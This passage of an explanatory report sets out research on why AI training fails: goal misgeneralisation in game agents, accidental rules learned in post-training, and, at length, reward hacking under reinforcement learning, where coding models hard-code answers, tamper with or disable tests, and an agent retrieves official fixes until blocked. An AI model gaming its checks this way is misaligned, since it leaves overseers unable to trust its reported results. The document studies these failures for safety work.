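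Shah and colleagues produced both failures in a single agent. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, and in training it could follow an expert bot that visited them correctly. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot through an obstacle course, collecting one penalty after another. Because it could still navigate well, it scored lower than an agent acting at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1.

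A model meets their definition if it could do the intended task (perhaps after a little tuning) but its behaviour fits some other task instead. The model doesn't have to be trained by reinforcement learning or represent a goal internally. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had exactly two unknowns, which the model had to ask the user about. When the expression was 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked, "What's 6?"

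Finding out which goal a model has learned takes further tests. In training, the coin agent could have been heading for the coin, for the wall behind it, or simply to the right. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. The agent's network also contained a critic, a part that estimates future reward and helps to train the policy. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, with no discernible difference whether or not a coin was there. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin: the policy moved right, while the critic valued being near the wall.

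In another of their games, the agent earned rewards only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. They trained it on levels with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. The scoring system in the boat race treated a means as an end, whereas here the agent learned to pursue the means even though the scoring was right. Langosco and colleagues suggest that such substitute goals are often easier to learn, because they are simpler or the agent comes across them more often.

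### Outer and inner alignment

Hubinger and colleagues gave this contrast its usual names in 2019. Outer alignment means that the training objective matches what people want, and inner alignment means that what the trained model pursues matches the training objective. The boat race was a failure of outer alignment, because the points didn't measure racing. The coin agent's reward was right, so it was a failure of inner alignment, at least if the choice of levels doesn't count as part of the objective.

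Their main concern was the narrower one that training might produce a model that itself searches for actions that score well on its own objective. They called this mesa-optimisation. An analogy from that debate is that evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but people mostly care about things like food and love. Langosco and colleagues repeat the analogy, but point out that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimisation and that goal misgeneralisation can happen without it. A simple habit of moving right would account for everything the coin agent did.

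### Goals that survive later training

A language model goes through several stages of training, and each may reward something different. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested whether the last stage determines what an agent pursues, using 298 agents in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, and most then trained on a different object. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, running 100 attempts for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Some of these objects had colours and shapes that no agent had been trained to reach.

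The agents chose between these objects quite consistently, although training had not rewarded any particular choice between most of them. For each agent, Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give every object a score, with the same kind of formula that turns reward differences into preferences in RLHF. In 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often.

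Preferences learned in the first stage persisted after the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned a weaker preference for the new feature. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to prefer red more strongly, but had a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on red crosses.

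Brown and Young explain these results with a simple model. Every feature has a value, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the value of the goal object until it reaches a target. In the simplest version, all features learn equally fast, they all start at 0, and the target is 1:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
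| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

After the first stage, a red cross is already worth 0.50 because it is red. The second stage only has to add the other 0.50, which it splits evenly between red and cross. Red therefore gains value, and cross gets half of what it would have got from the second stage alone. Diamond keeps its value because it isn't part of a red cross, so the second stage doesn't change it.

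The full version lets features learn at different speeds and affect one another. It describes each agent with 10 numbers, whereas the networks have 4.8 million parameters, and it correctly identified the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases. A version that used only the last stage managed 77.3%. A version that used both stages but ignored their order got 87.1%, so it matters much more what an agent has trained on than when. (These figures partly reflect predictions about whether the agent would reach any object at all. On choices between the two objects alone, the full version was right 79.0% of the time.)

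Shape mattered more than colour for most of these agents. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, by contrast, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. It seems hard to guess in advance which feature a network will prefer, but Brown and Young show that one can predict a good deal after measuring some agents of the same kind. They used one type of network, one training algorithm and at most two stages, and trained each agent only once. It is unknown whether language models follow similar arithmetic.

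### Accidental lessons in language models

Language models pick up accidental rules from their later training. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces many of these rules to the way developers assemble training data from separate chunks. Each chunk is meant to teach one kind of behaviour, such as writing code, refusing harmful requests or correcting a user's mistake. The prompts in a chunk also share a vocabulary or a layout, and the model may learn to treat these as signals for the behaviour. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, it answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13.

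Murray and colleagues built an automated search for such failures. A language model writes prompts to fit several randomly chosen descriptions, such as "the query is in Russian". The model under test answers them, a judging model scores how badly each answer fails, and the search then favours the descriptions behind the worst answers in the next round. It found misplaced behaviour in all seven models they tested. 52% of the final prompts triggered unwarranted contradiction in Haiku 4.5, and 9% did in Claude Opus 4.5. Because the search selects for the worst prompts, these percentages are weak evidence of how often ordinary users run into the problem. The failures generally didn't depend on exact wording. When the researchers rephrased each prompt in 20 ways, failure rates generally remained in the tens of per cent, except for misplaced mathematics, which was rare to begin with.

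To find causes, the researchers studied Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published all its training data. Tülu 3 sometimes writes unrequested code when a prompt uses formal language. The formal word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses are in one collection of programming tasks.

Murray and colleagues found a more damaging example in a mathematics collection that made up 6.8% of the fine-tuning data. Its prompts often used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and 65% of its answers used sympy, a software package for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run sympy, so it may invent the output. When the researchers added LaTeX to other mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the model used sympy 50% more often and got fewer answers right. The habit persisted after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics, though one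 might have expected that training to remove it.

Murray and colleagues could test one cause directly. About 250 training prompts had the form "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", with answers saying that he didn't. Two rules fit these examples equally well: deny false claims about inventors, or deny any claim about an inventor that comes in this form. After training, Tülu 3 gave answers that wrongly said Benjamin Franklin did not invent the lightning rod. The researchers trained new versions with different numbers of these examples. Removing the examples made false denials less common, and so did adding examples in which the claim was true. All the versions still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

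This is the clearest evidence so far that underspecified data can cause a failure in a language model even when the score has no fault. The evidence is limited because the researchers traced behaviour only to the supervised fine-tuning data and didn't repeat the reinforcement learning for each version. The failures are also mostly embarrassing rather than dangerous. Whether narrow training can produce broader misconduct (emergent misalignment) is a separate question.

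### Would broader training data solve it?

A sceptic could argue that all these failures come from narrow data and that broader data would fix them. Much of the evidence supports this. Moving the coin in 2% of levels worked, and so did adding true claims about inventors. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to gather apples and avoid monsters in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after all the monsters were dead. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps didn't have this problem. The pneumonia network also did better in Indiana when trained on two hospitals (0.815) than when trained on only one (0.725 and 0.756), although with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. Today's language models train on far more varied material than any of these agents, so the problem may already be shrinking.

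The main reply is that the data must vary in the right respect, and somebody has to know which respect that is. CoinRun already had 100,000 levels with different obstacles and layouts, but the coin's position never varied. Combining data from two hospitals gave the pneumonia network more varied X-rays, but it also introduced a shortcut that neither hospital's data contained alone.

A little variation in training isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in a maze, first with the cheese always in the top right corner and then with it anywhere in a region around that corner. As the region grew, the agents got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

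Some situations also arise only once a model is good at its task. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping more trees always increased its reward, so all its experience was consistent with both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Once it became skilled, it usually cleared the whole forest, then got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. In a version where trees couldn't grow back once they were all gone, it could not recover after clearing the forest.

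Broader data is therefore a good remedy for failures that people have found or can imagine. It gives much less assurance about other failures, and adding examples doesn't reveal how many of them remain.

### Testing on requirements held back

Aligned-PAC, the framework proposed by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, offers a way to estimate how much is left. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the branch of learning theory behind the bounds on the generalisation gap.) It describes what people want as a large population of requirements, each of which is a triple:

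(loss function, distribution of situations, threshold).

To meet a requirement, the model must keep its average loss within the threshold. For the coin agent, the loss could be 1 for missing the coin and 0 for getting it. One requirement might apply this loss, with a threshold of 0.05, to levels where the coin is at the end, and another might use levels where the coin is halfway along. The aim is to minimise the probability that the model fails a requirement drawn at random from the population. Ordinary learning is the special case with a single requirement and no threshold.

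To compare results on the training requirements with results on fresh ones, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the model a penalty on each requirement. The penalty is zero if the model meets the threshold, and otherwise it is the square of the amount by which the loss exceeds it. With all losses and thresholds between 0 and 1,

misalignment gap = average penalty over the whole population − average penalty over the training requirements.

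Their first theorem says how much testing it takes to estimate this gap to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. It is enough to draw

N = 8 × ln(4/δ) / ε² fresh requirements,

rounded up, and to test each on 1/ε new examples. The same number of draws from the training requirements, with repeats allowed, gives the other half of the comparison. For an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence, ln(4/0.05) is 4.38, so N is 8 × 4.38 / 0.01, or 3,506. Each needs 10 examples, which makes 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples in all.

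With 3,506 requirements, chance variation between them can shift each average by up to 0.025. Using only 10 examples per requirement can add another 0.025 of error. Each average is therefore within 0.05 of its true value, and the difference between the two averages is within 0.1 of its true value. The model's size doesn't affect these limits, just as it doesn't in an ordinary test on held-out data.

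An error of 0.1 is less precise than it sounds because the penalties are squared. Suppose a model meets every training requirement but fails every other requirement by 0.3. Its misalignment gap is 0.3², or 0.09, which the test can't reliably distinguish from zero. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples. With a more elaborate method in the same paper, the number of examples grows more slowly, but the number of requirements must still grow with 1/ε².

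Another theorem looks more useful for many purposes. It covers a simple test in which the model must pass every requirement drawn. With 60 requirements and 35 examples for each, or only 2,100 examples in total, a model that fails more than 10% of the population of requirements by a margin of over 0.1 has less than a 5% chance of passing the test. However, a good model whose loss is right at some threshold may fail by bad luck.

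Neither theorem predicts whether training will produce a model that passes. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call this the principal open question. They also leave open how to construct the population of requirements. A long list of near-duplicates would miss important aspects of a task. They suggest having an AI system propose requirements and search for missing ones, but warn that it might share blind spots with the model under test.

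All the guarantees apply only to that population. Someone could write thousands of requirements for CoinRun about monsters, lava, gaps and scenery, hold half of them back, and find a misalignment gap close to zero. If none of the requirements involves moving the coin, an agent that only runs to the right can pass them all.

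## The case for reinforcement learning: what trial and error reinforces

Engineers choose every picture that a cow detector learns from. In reinforcement learning, they choose the tasks and the grader, but the model produces the attempts it learns from. If the model starts to cheat slightly more often and the grader rewards the cheating, its next batch of training data will contain more cheating. People who consider reinforcement learning the most important explanation for AI failures think this loop explains more than flawed scores or missing examples do. A flaw in a grader has no effect on training until some attempt exploits it, and then training makes such attempts more common.

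### Episodes, exploration and credit

An episode is one complete attempt at a task. For a coding agent, it might start with a bug report, run through a hundred commands and end when the agent submits a fix. The return is the total reward over the episode, often with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps later counts as 0.37. Language models often get a single reward at the end of the attempt, with no discount, so the return equals that reward.

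Exploration means trying different actions to find out how much reward each one brings. A language model explores by drawing each token at random from the probabilities it assigns, so the same task produces different attempts, most of them close to what the model would usually do.

Credit assignment means working out which of an attempt's many actions earned the reward. The simplest methods give every action in a successful attempt the same credit. If an agent reads the bug report, makes a pointless edit and then finds the fix, training strengthens all three actions. Over many attempts, the pointless edit isn't strengthened overall, because it appears equally often in failures. But a trick that fools the grader appears mostly in attempts graded as successes, so training does strengthen it over time.

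The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen team, 2026) describes the problem in Alibaba's open programming model. The reward depended mainly on whether the agent finished the task. The team notes that a correct result doesn't imply good work along the way, so it also penalised the exact tokens in which the agent wrote a malformed command. A simple rule can detect a malformed command, but it is much harder to write one that detects the step at which an agent gave up on the problem and began targeting the test instead.

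### The policy gradient

Write π(a) for the probability that the policy makes attempt a, and R(a) for the reward of that attempt. The expected reward is then

J = the sum, over all attempts a, of π(a) × R(a).

Changing the parameters changes π(a) but not R(a), so

slope of J = the sum of R(a) × (slope of π(a)).

Nobody can add this up over every possible attempt. But the slope of ln π(a) is the slope of π(a) divided by π(a), which means that the slope of π(a) equals π(a) × (slope of ln π(a)). Substituting this gives

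slope of J = the sum of π(a) × R(a) × (slope of ln π(a)),

which is the average of reward × (slope of ln π) over the attempts the policy actually makes. This is the policy gradient. To estimate it, engineers let the model make some attempts, score them, and nudge the parameters to make each attempt more likely in proportion to its reward.

Reinforcement learning can use almost anything as a grader because the reward, unlike a spam filter's loss, doesn't need a slope. The slope used in training comes from the policy's own probabilities, so even a pass-or-fail test works.

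If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, failed attempts add nothing to the average. The update is then the ordinary cross-entropy update, with the model's own successful attempts used as the right answers. The model therefore learns to imitate whichever of its attempts the grader marked as successful.

Engineers can also subtract a constant b, called a baseline, from every reward. This makes the estimate from a small sample less noisy. It doesn't change the estimate's average, because the probabilities of all attempts always add up to 1 and so their slopes add up to 0. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

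### How an exploit takes over

Suppose a model can attack a set of programming tasks in two ways. Honest work passes the tests 20% of the time, and an exploit passes 90% of the time. The model uses the exploit with probability p = σ(w), where w is its only parameter. Its expected reward is

0.9 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7 × p.

The slope of σ(w) is p × (1 − p), so the expected gradient is 0.7 × p × (1 − p). Let w move along this gradient continuously, with one unit of training time equal to a total step size of 1. The time from w₁ to w₂ is then

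(F(w₂) − F(w₁)) / 0.7, where F(w) = 2w + e^w − e^(−w).

Starting with the exploit in 1% of attempts gives:

| Exploit's share of attempts | Training time so far | Average reward | Tasks solved honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.21 | 19.8% |
| 10% | 136 | 0.27 | 18% |
| 50% | 155 | 0.55 | 10% |
| 90% | 174 | 0.83 | 2% |

The exploit takes about 136 units to go from 1% to 10% of attempts, and only 19 more to reach 50%. On a graph, its share would look flat for most of the run and then jump. The same rule and the same grader strengthen the exploit throughout, but progress is slow at first because an exploit that appears in 1% of attempts supplies very little training data about itself.

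How long the exploit takes to spread depends heavily on its starting share. From 0.1%, it would take about 1,290 units just to reach 1%. If the share is exactly zero, the gradient is also zero and the exploit never appears, however highly the grader would have scored it, because training only reinforces strategies that the model tries.

Real runs can show the same late, fast rise. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), sustained cheating began only around step 164, and its rate climbed to about 65% over the final sixty steps. But from about step 27 the researchers could already detect the model assessing whether its own answers were correct, and from about step 103 they could detect it reasoning about how to exploit the grader.

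The two-strategy example follows the expected gradient, but real training learns from a handful of random attempts, so an exploit found early by luck can take over sooner. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) ran reinforcement learning 325 times on programming problems with known loopholes, using two small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They defined onset as the first step at which half the attempts cheated. Onset varied between runs with identical settings. The initial rate of cheating alone didn't determine it either, since some models that cheated more at the start reached onset later. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem all affected onset.

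In one of their environments, the model could see a few of the tests. At first, most attempts that passed only those tests were ordinary wrong solutions, and attempts that plainly hard-coded the expected answers were much rarer. Hard-coding eventually dominated, as one would expect if it passed more reliably, as the exploit does in the example.

Honest work also never improves in the example, and this changes the result more than the noise does. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a checking program that accepts all correct answers and some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Let p now be the chance that the program accepts an answer, and q the hacks' share of accepted answers. In the simplest version of their model, correct answers, hacks and rejected answers each have one parameter of their own, and the log of the odds of a hack against a correct answer grows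 at the rate

p × (1 − p) × (2q − 1).

This is positive only if q is above one half. If 20% of answers are correct and 1% are hacks, q is about 5% and training favours the correct answers, because there are more of them to reinforce. If hacks already outnumber correct answers, training widens their lead. In a real network the three kinds of answer share parameters, so the general condition has a further term for how far learning to answer correctly also makes hacks more likely, and this term can favour either hacks or correct answers.

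So an exploit does best where the model has stopped improving at the honest task or could never do it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports something like this in an experiment with number puzzles. Some models turned to cheating when their honest performance levelled off, but others abandoned correct solutions they had already been finding.

### PPO and GRPO

The plain policy gradient is noisy, and one bad batch can push a model a long way. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits the damage. For each action it computes the ratio of the action's new probability to its probability when the model made the attempt, and maximises the average of

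the smaller of (ratio × advantage) and (ratio, kept between 0.8 and 1.2, × advantage).

The limits of 0.8 and 1.2 are typical. Once an update has made a good action 20% more likely, raising its probability further doesn't improve the objective for that batch. This slows the learning of an exploit but doesn't prevent it. An action that starts at a probability of 1% and becomes 20% more likely with every batch passes 50% after 22 batches. PPO usually gets its baseline from a critic, like the one in the coin agent's network.

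Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024, does without the critic. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the advantage of each is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The success gets (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 = +2.65, and each failure gets −0.38. Other results give:

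| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When only one attempt succeeds, that success counts seven times as much as each success does when seven attempts succeed. This makes sense when the rare success is a real solution to a hard problem, but a rare exploit gets the same bonus.

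If the task is impossible to do honestly, eight honest attempts all fail, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing. Sooner or later a group includes one exploit that works. The exploit gets an advantage of +2.65, and the seven honest attempts get −0.38 each, however careful they were. Over the whole run, honest work on this task never receives a positive advantage. On a feasible task where two honest attempts also passed, the exploit and those two attempts would each get only +1.29.

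Rare exploits turn up sooner in larger groups of attempts. If 1% of attempts use an exploit, a group of 16 has a 15% chance of including at least one, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance. Deng and colleagues tried groups of 16 to 64 and found that larger groups could make cheating start earlier. They also found that cheating started earlier when easy problems came first, a common practice, than under many other orderings. They suggest that this ordering bunches the hard problems at the end, where correct solutions are too rare to compete with an exploit.

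These effects are regular enough to predict. Their simulator, fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, predicted the typical onset for the larger one with an error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of the larger model. They also used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the same problems, which delayed onset by an average of 96.6% in real training. Because the grader and the problems hadn't changed, this is good evidence that the course of training itself matters.

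### Checked by a program, on a faulty task

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program can set the reward by running the model's code and comparing the output. Flattery can't raise this reward as it can a reward model's score, but the check is narrow. Wang and colleagues point out that rewarding only the final answer gives the same reward to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

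Test programs also contain mistakes, and the two main kinds affect training differently. A test that is too weak accepts some wrong solutions, so both exploits and honest work can earn reward. An incorrect test rejects correct solutions, so only attempts that get around the test can earn reward, as in the impossible task above. This second kind of mistake can look harmless because the test seems merely too strict.

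OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed that such tasks are not rare. That test has 500 problems, and training sets are far larger. One part of the training process for Qwen3-Coder-Next produced about 800,000 programming tasks. If only 1% of those were faulty, the model would be trained on 8,000 faulty tasks.

The Qwen team used AI agents to build the environments for another set of tasks, and found that these agents took shortcuts of their own, leaving checks that didn't work. So the team trained a model specifically to build environments, automatically detected broken checks, and had another agent remove ambiguous tasks and tests that didn't match their tasks. Before reinforcement learning, they also measured how often attempts at each task passed, and dropped tasks that were too easy or whose failures looked like noise.

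Developers can't tell from pass rates alone whether a model is cheating. A task on which one attempt in twenty succeeds by cheating has the same pass rate as a hard task on which one attempt in twenty succeeds honestly, and developers want plenty of hard tasks. Moya and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose two worlds have the same checking program, but every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Training produces the same record in both, with identical probabilities, so no monitor that uses only this record can tell them apart without other information about which answers are correct.

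### Does training really reinforce cheating?

In one sense, reinforcement learning must reinforce cheating that works, since the policy gradient strengthens whatever scores well. How often this happens in realistic training is an open question, and the Qwen team has some of the most direct evidence. Their agent practised on bugs from real public software projects, where the official fix is usually available online. Although the team had already removed the obvious traces of the fixes from the agent's working copy, the agent found new ways to retrieve the fixes in the later stages of training. Cutting off the network would have stopped this, but the agent needed it for legitimate work, such as installing software.

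They therefore added a blocker, which stopped commands that looked like attempts to fetch the project's history and told the agent they were prohibited. The team plotted the agent's benchmark performance over training with and without the blocker. They report that the agent learned to retrieve the answers as it became more capable when there was no blocker. Their manual inspection found that cheating effectively disappeared with the blocker in place, and the agent's average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130 as it learned to work through longer problems. The report gives no cheating rates, so the size of the effect is hard to judge, but it is a rare example of a serious model learning exploits in training that nobody had shown it.

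Comparing finished models can show how much their behaviour differs, but it makes the cause hard to isolate. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural opportunities to cheat, such as skipping a required check or reading the answer from a stray file. Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share their architecture and pretraining. V3, whose later training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, cheated in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9%. The gap appeared in all four families of tasks. Thaman calls this an observational comparison because the two models' later training differed in more than the presence of reinforcement learning.

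The same benchmark shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model cheat. Thaman describes it as one part of a broader training process for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and neither model cheated on the standard tasks. When he made the honest route longer without changing the opportunities to cheat, their cheating rates rose to 1.8% and 1.2%, and R1-Zero's rose to 22.3%. Neither Claude increase is statistically significant alone, but none of the 13 models cheated less on the harder tasks. This fits the worked example, where the outcome depends on how often honest work is rewarded compared with the exploit.

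*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) provides a somewhat cleaner test by comparing four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first further with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The second model exploited its instructions or scoring more often in every pair, with increases of 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already learned from the written reasoning of other reinforcement-trained models. On average, the rate roughly quadrupled in coding settings and rose by 43% elsewhere, which makes sense if much of the training was on code. Part of the rise may be due to greater ability, since some of the first models struggled to get far enough in the harder settings to cheat at all.

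### Asking the model not to

If cheating came from misunderstanding the task, clearer instructions should fix it. METR, an organisation that evaluates leading AI models, tried this in 2025. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results:

| Addition to the prompt | Attempts that cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
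| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The code will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

None of the additions to the prompt helped much, and the model cheated more often with the politest one. If each figure comes from a few dozen attempts or fewer, most of the differences between them could be chance. We can safely conclude that the model kept cheating in most attempts, whatever the prompt asked. Training may have strengthened a habit that a sentence in the prompt couldn't easily override, though the table can't show where the habit came from.

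Other results are less bleak. A one-week project on BlueDot's blog repeated the test with OpenAI's o3, which cheated in all ten attempts. Spelling out the rules made no difference, but adding a warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced cheating to three attempts in ten. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that explicit prohibitions, or a way to decline the task, substantially reduced exploitation in their settings but did not eliminate it.

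### When training fails to produce cheating

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, tried to train models to cheat and mostly failed. *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploitable grader, and each problem contained hints from which a model could work out the exploit. The group trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and varied the settings widely. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

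Qwen3 models cheat in other environments, so resistance to cheating can't be the whole explanation. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in another hackable environment, where they ended up cheating 79% and 75% of the time, respectively. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built three environments, including one about medical conversations, in which the 4-billion-parameter model starts cheating without any prompting.

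Exploration offers a better explanation. The 26 kinds of exploit are spread over 750 problems, so each kind has only about 29 on average. A model that stumbles on one kind gets little practice at cheating unless it generalises to other kinds. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models don't. After supervised fine-tuning on 13 kinds of exploit, a Qwen3 model used unfamiliar kinds less than 5% of the time when nobody asked it to cheat. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, did so about 25% of the time.

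Rarity seems to have prevented reward hacking elsewhere too. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), graders favoured particular quirks of style, and the models usually learned to exploit them. The exceptions were two runs, one where graders favoured a polite closing tone and one where they favoured rigid formatting in answers to medical questions. Both quirks were unusual for the kind of task, and the paper's hypothesis is that the models hardly ever produced them and so had little chance to discover that the quirks raised their scores. Confirming this would take longer runs.

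### Doesn't supervised training do the same?

Rogero points out that reward hacking doesn't require reinforcement learning, citing the pneumonia classifier, which learned its hospital shortcut from a fixed set of labelled X-rays. If any training on a proxy can go wrong like this, people may just have looked hardest for such failures in reinforcement learning.

Proxies cause trouble in both, as the objection says, but a fixed dataset limits it. The classifier could use only shortcuts that were already in its X-rays. Using the hospital as a clue didn't bring in more X-rays from Mount Sinai, so the shortcut never became more common in the data. An agent that finds a way round its tests will find it again in the next batch, and can then refine it. It can also discover methods that appear in no dataset.

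Khalifa and colleagues separated the effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In their puzzles, a model has to combine some numbers into a target number. It can edit both the file with the puzzle and the file with the test, so it can pass by solving the puzzle or by tampering. They first fine-tuned models on all 15,599 worked solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini that passed the test, including the roughly 1.2% that passed by cheating. The models still almost never cheated after this supervised stage. Many of them learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two ended up cheating in over 96% of attempts.

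A further experiment kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and changed only the share that contained cheating. Small models began cheating earlier in reinforcement learning when that share was 10% or 20% than when it was 5%. The worked example predicts this pattern, because a higher starting share means a shorter wait.

This is a strong reply to the objection, but it concedes that although reinforcement learning amplified the cheating, earlier training largely determined whether there was any to amplify and what form it took. When Khalifa and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning, only two of eight models learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzles. A model that had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone changed the puzzle to fit an answer it could reach, whereas one fine-tuned on o4-mini's solutions disabled the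 test, as some of those solutions had. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, went through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and still almost never cheated, which the researchers tentatively attributed to differences in its earlier training.

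## The case for pretraining: what the model learned before it was corrected

People who emphasise pretraining generalise from Khalifa and colleagues' number puzzles to later training in general. They think that what a model has already learned largely determines how a correction changes it. In their view, the correction makes the model answer more like some character from its pretraining text, and the model also takes on that character's other habits, which the correction did not address.

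### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave the idea this name in *The Persona Selection Model*, but they credit earlier writers with the idea. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

The first claim is that pretraining produces a network that can simulate many personas, based on real people, fictional characters, and real or invented AI systems. It does so because the next line of a novel or a forum argument is easier to predict with some model of the speaker's beliefs, aims and manner. The second claim is that later training refines one persona, the Assistant, the character whose lines the model writes in a chat. The Assistant's traits then largely explain how the chatbot behaves.

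Some of what the Assistant produces is hard to trace to anything but pretraining. The researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning for it, with words about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", a common goal for the AI in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training would have encouraged that goal. (The opening words all but demanded a secret goal, so this is evidence of where the model gets its material, and not that Claude wants paperclips.)

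One way to predict how training on a response y to an input x will change the Assistant is to ask what sort of character would give that response. The training should make the Assistant more like that character, including in situations unrelated to x.

The idea can be written as a mixture:

probability of a text = the sum, over characters, of (the character's probability) × (the text's probability given that character).

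Bayes' rule then updates the characters' probabilities after an example. It multiplies each character's probability by the probability that this character would have produced the example, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose there are only three characters. The helpful one has a probability of 98%, the careless one 1.9% and the malicious one 0.1%. Asked for ordinary code, they produce insecure code with probabilities of 0.01, 0.3 and 0.8. Seeing insecure code again and again changes their probabilities like this:

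| Insecure examples seen | Helpful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 70% | 26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | almost 0 | 12% | 88% |

Carelessness seems a likely explanation for two insecure programs, but five in a row look deliberate. Suppose the malicious character gives harmful answers to half of all questions about money, and the other two characters never do. The examples have then raised the chance of a harmful answer about money from 0.05% to 44%, although none of them mentioned money.

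If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters would be equally likely to write it. Seeing the code would then multiply each character's probability by the same number, and rescaling would return the probabilities to their original values.

This is an analogy to training, which doesn't apply Bayes' rule. There is some reason to expect the two to agree on direction. Imagine a network that stored a score s for each character and gave the character a probability of e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all characters. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a character's score would then be

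(its probability before the example) − (its probability after the example, by Bayes' rule).

Gradient descent would therefore raise the scores of the characters that Bayes' rule favours. Real networks may not store such neat scores, and the illustration also greatly exaggerates the effect of each example. It gives the malicious character a probability of 99.9% after ten examples, whereas real models have trained on thousands of such examples and still answered most questions acceptably. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to treat fine-tuning as nothing more than this kind of updating.

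### Emergent misalignment

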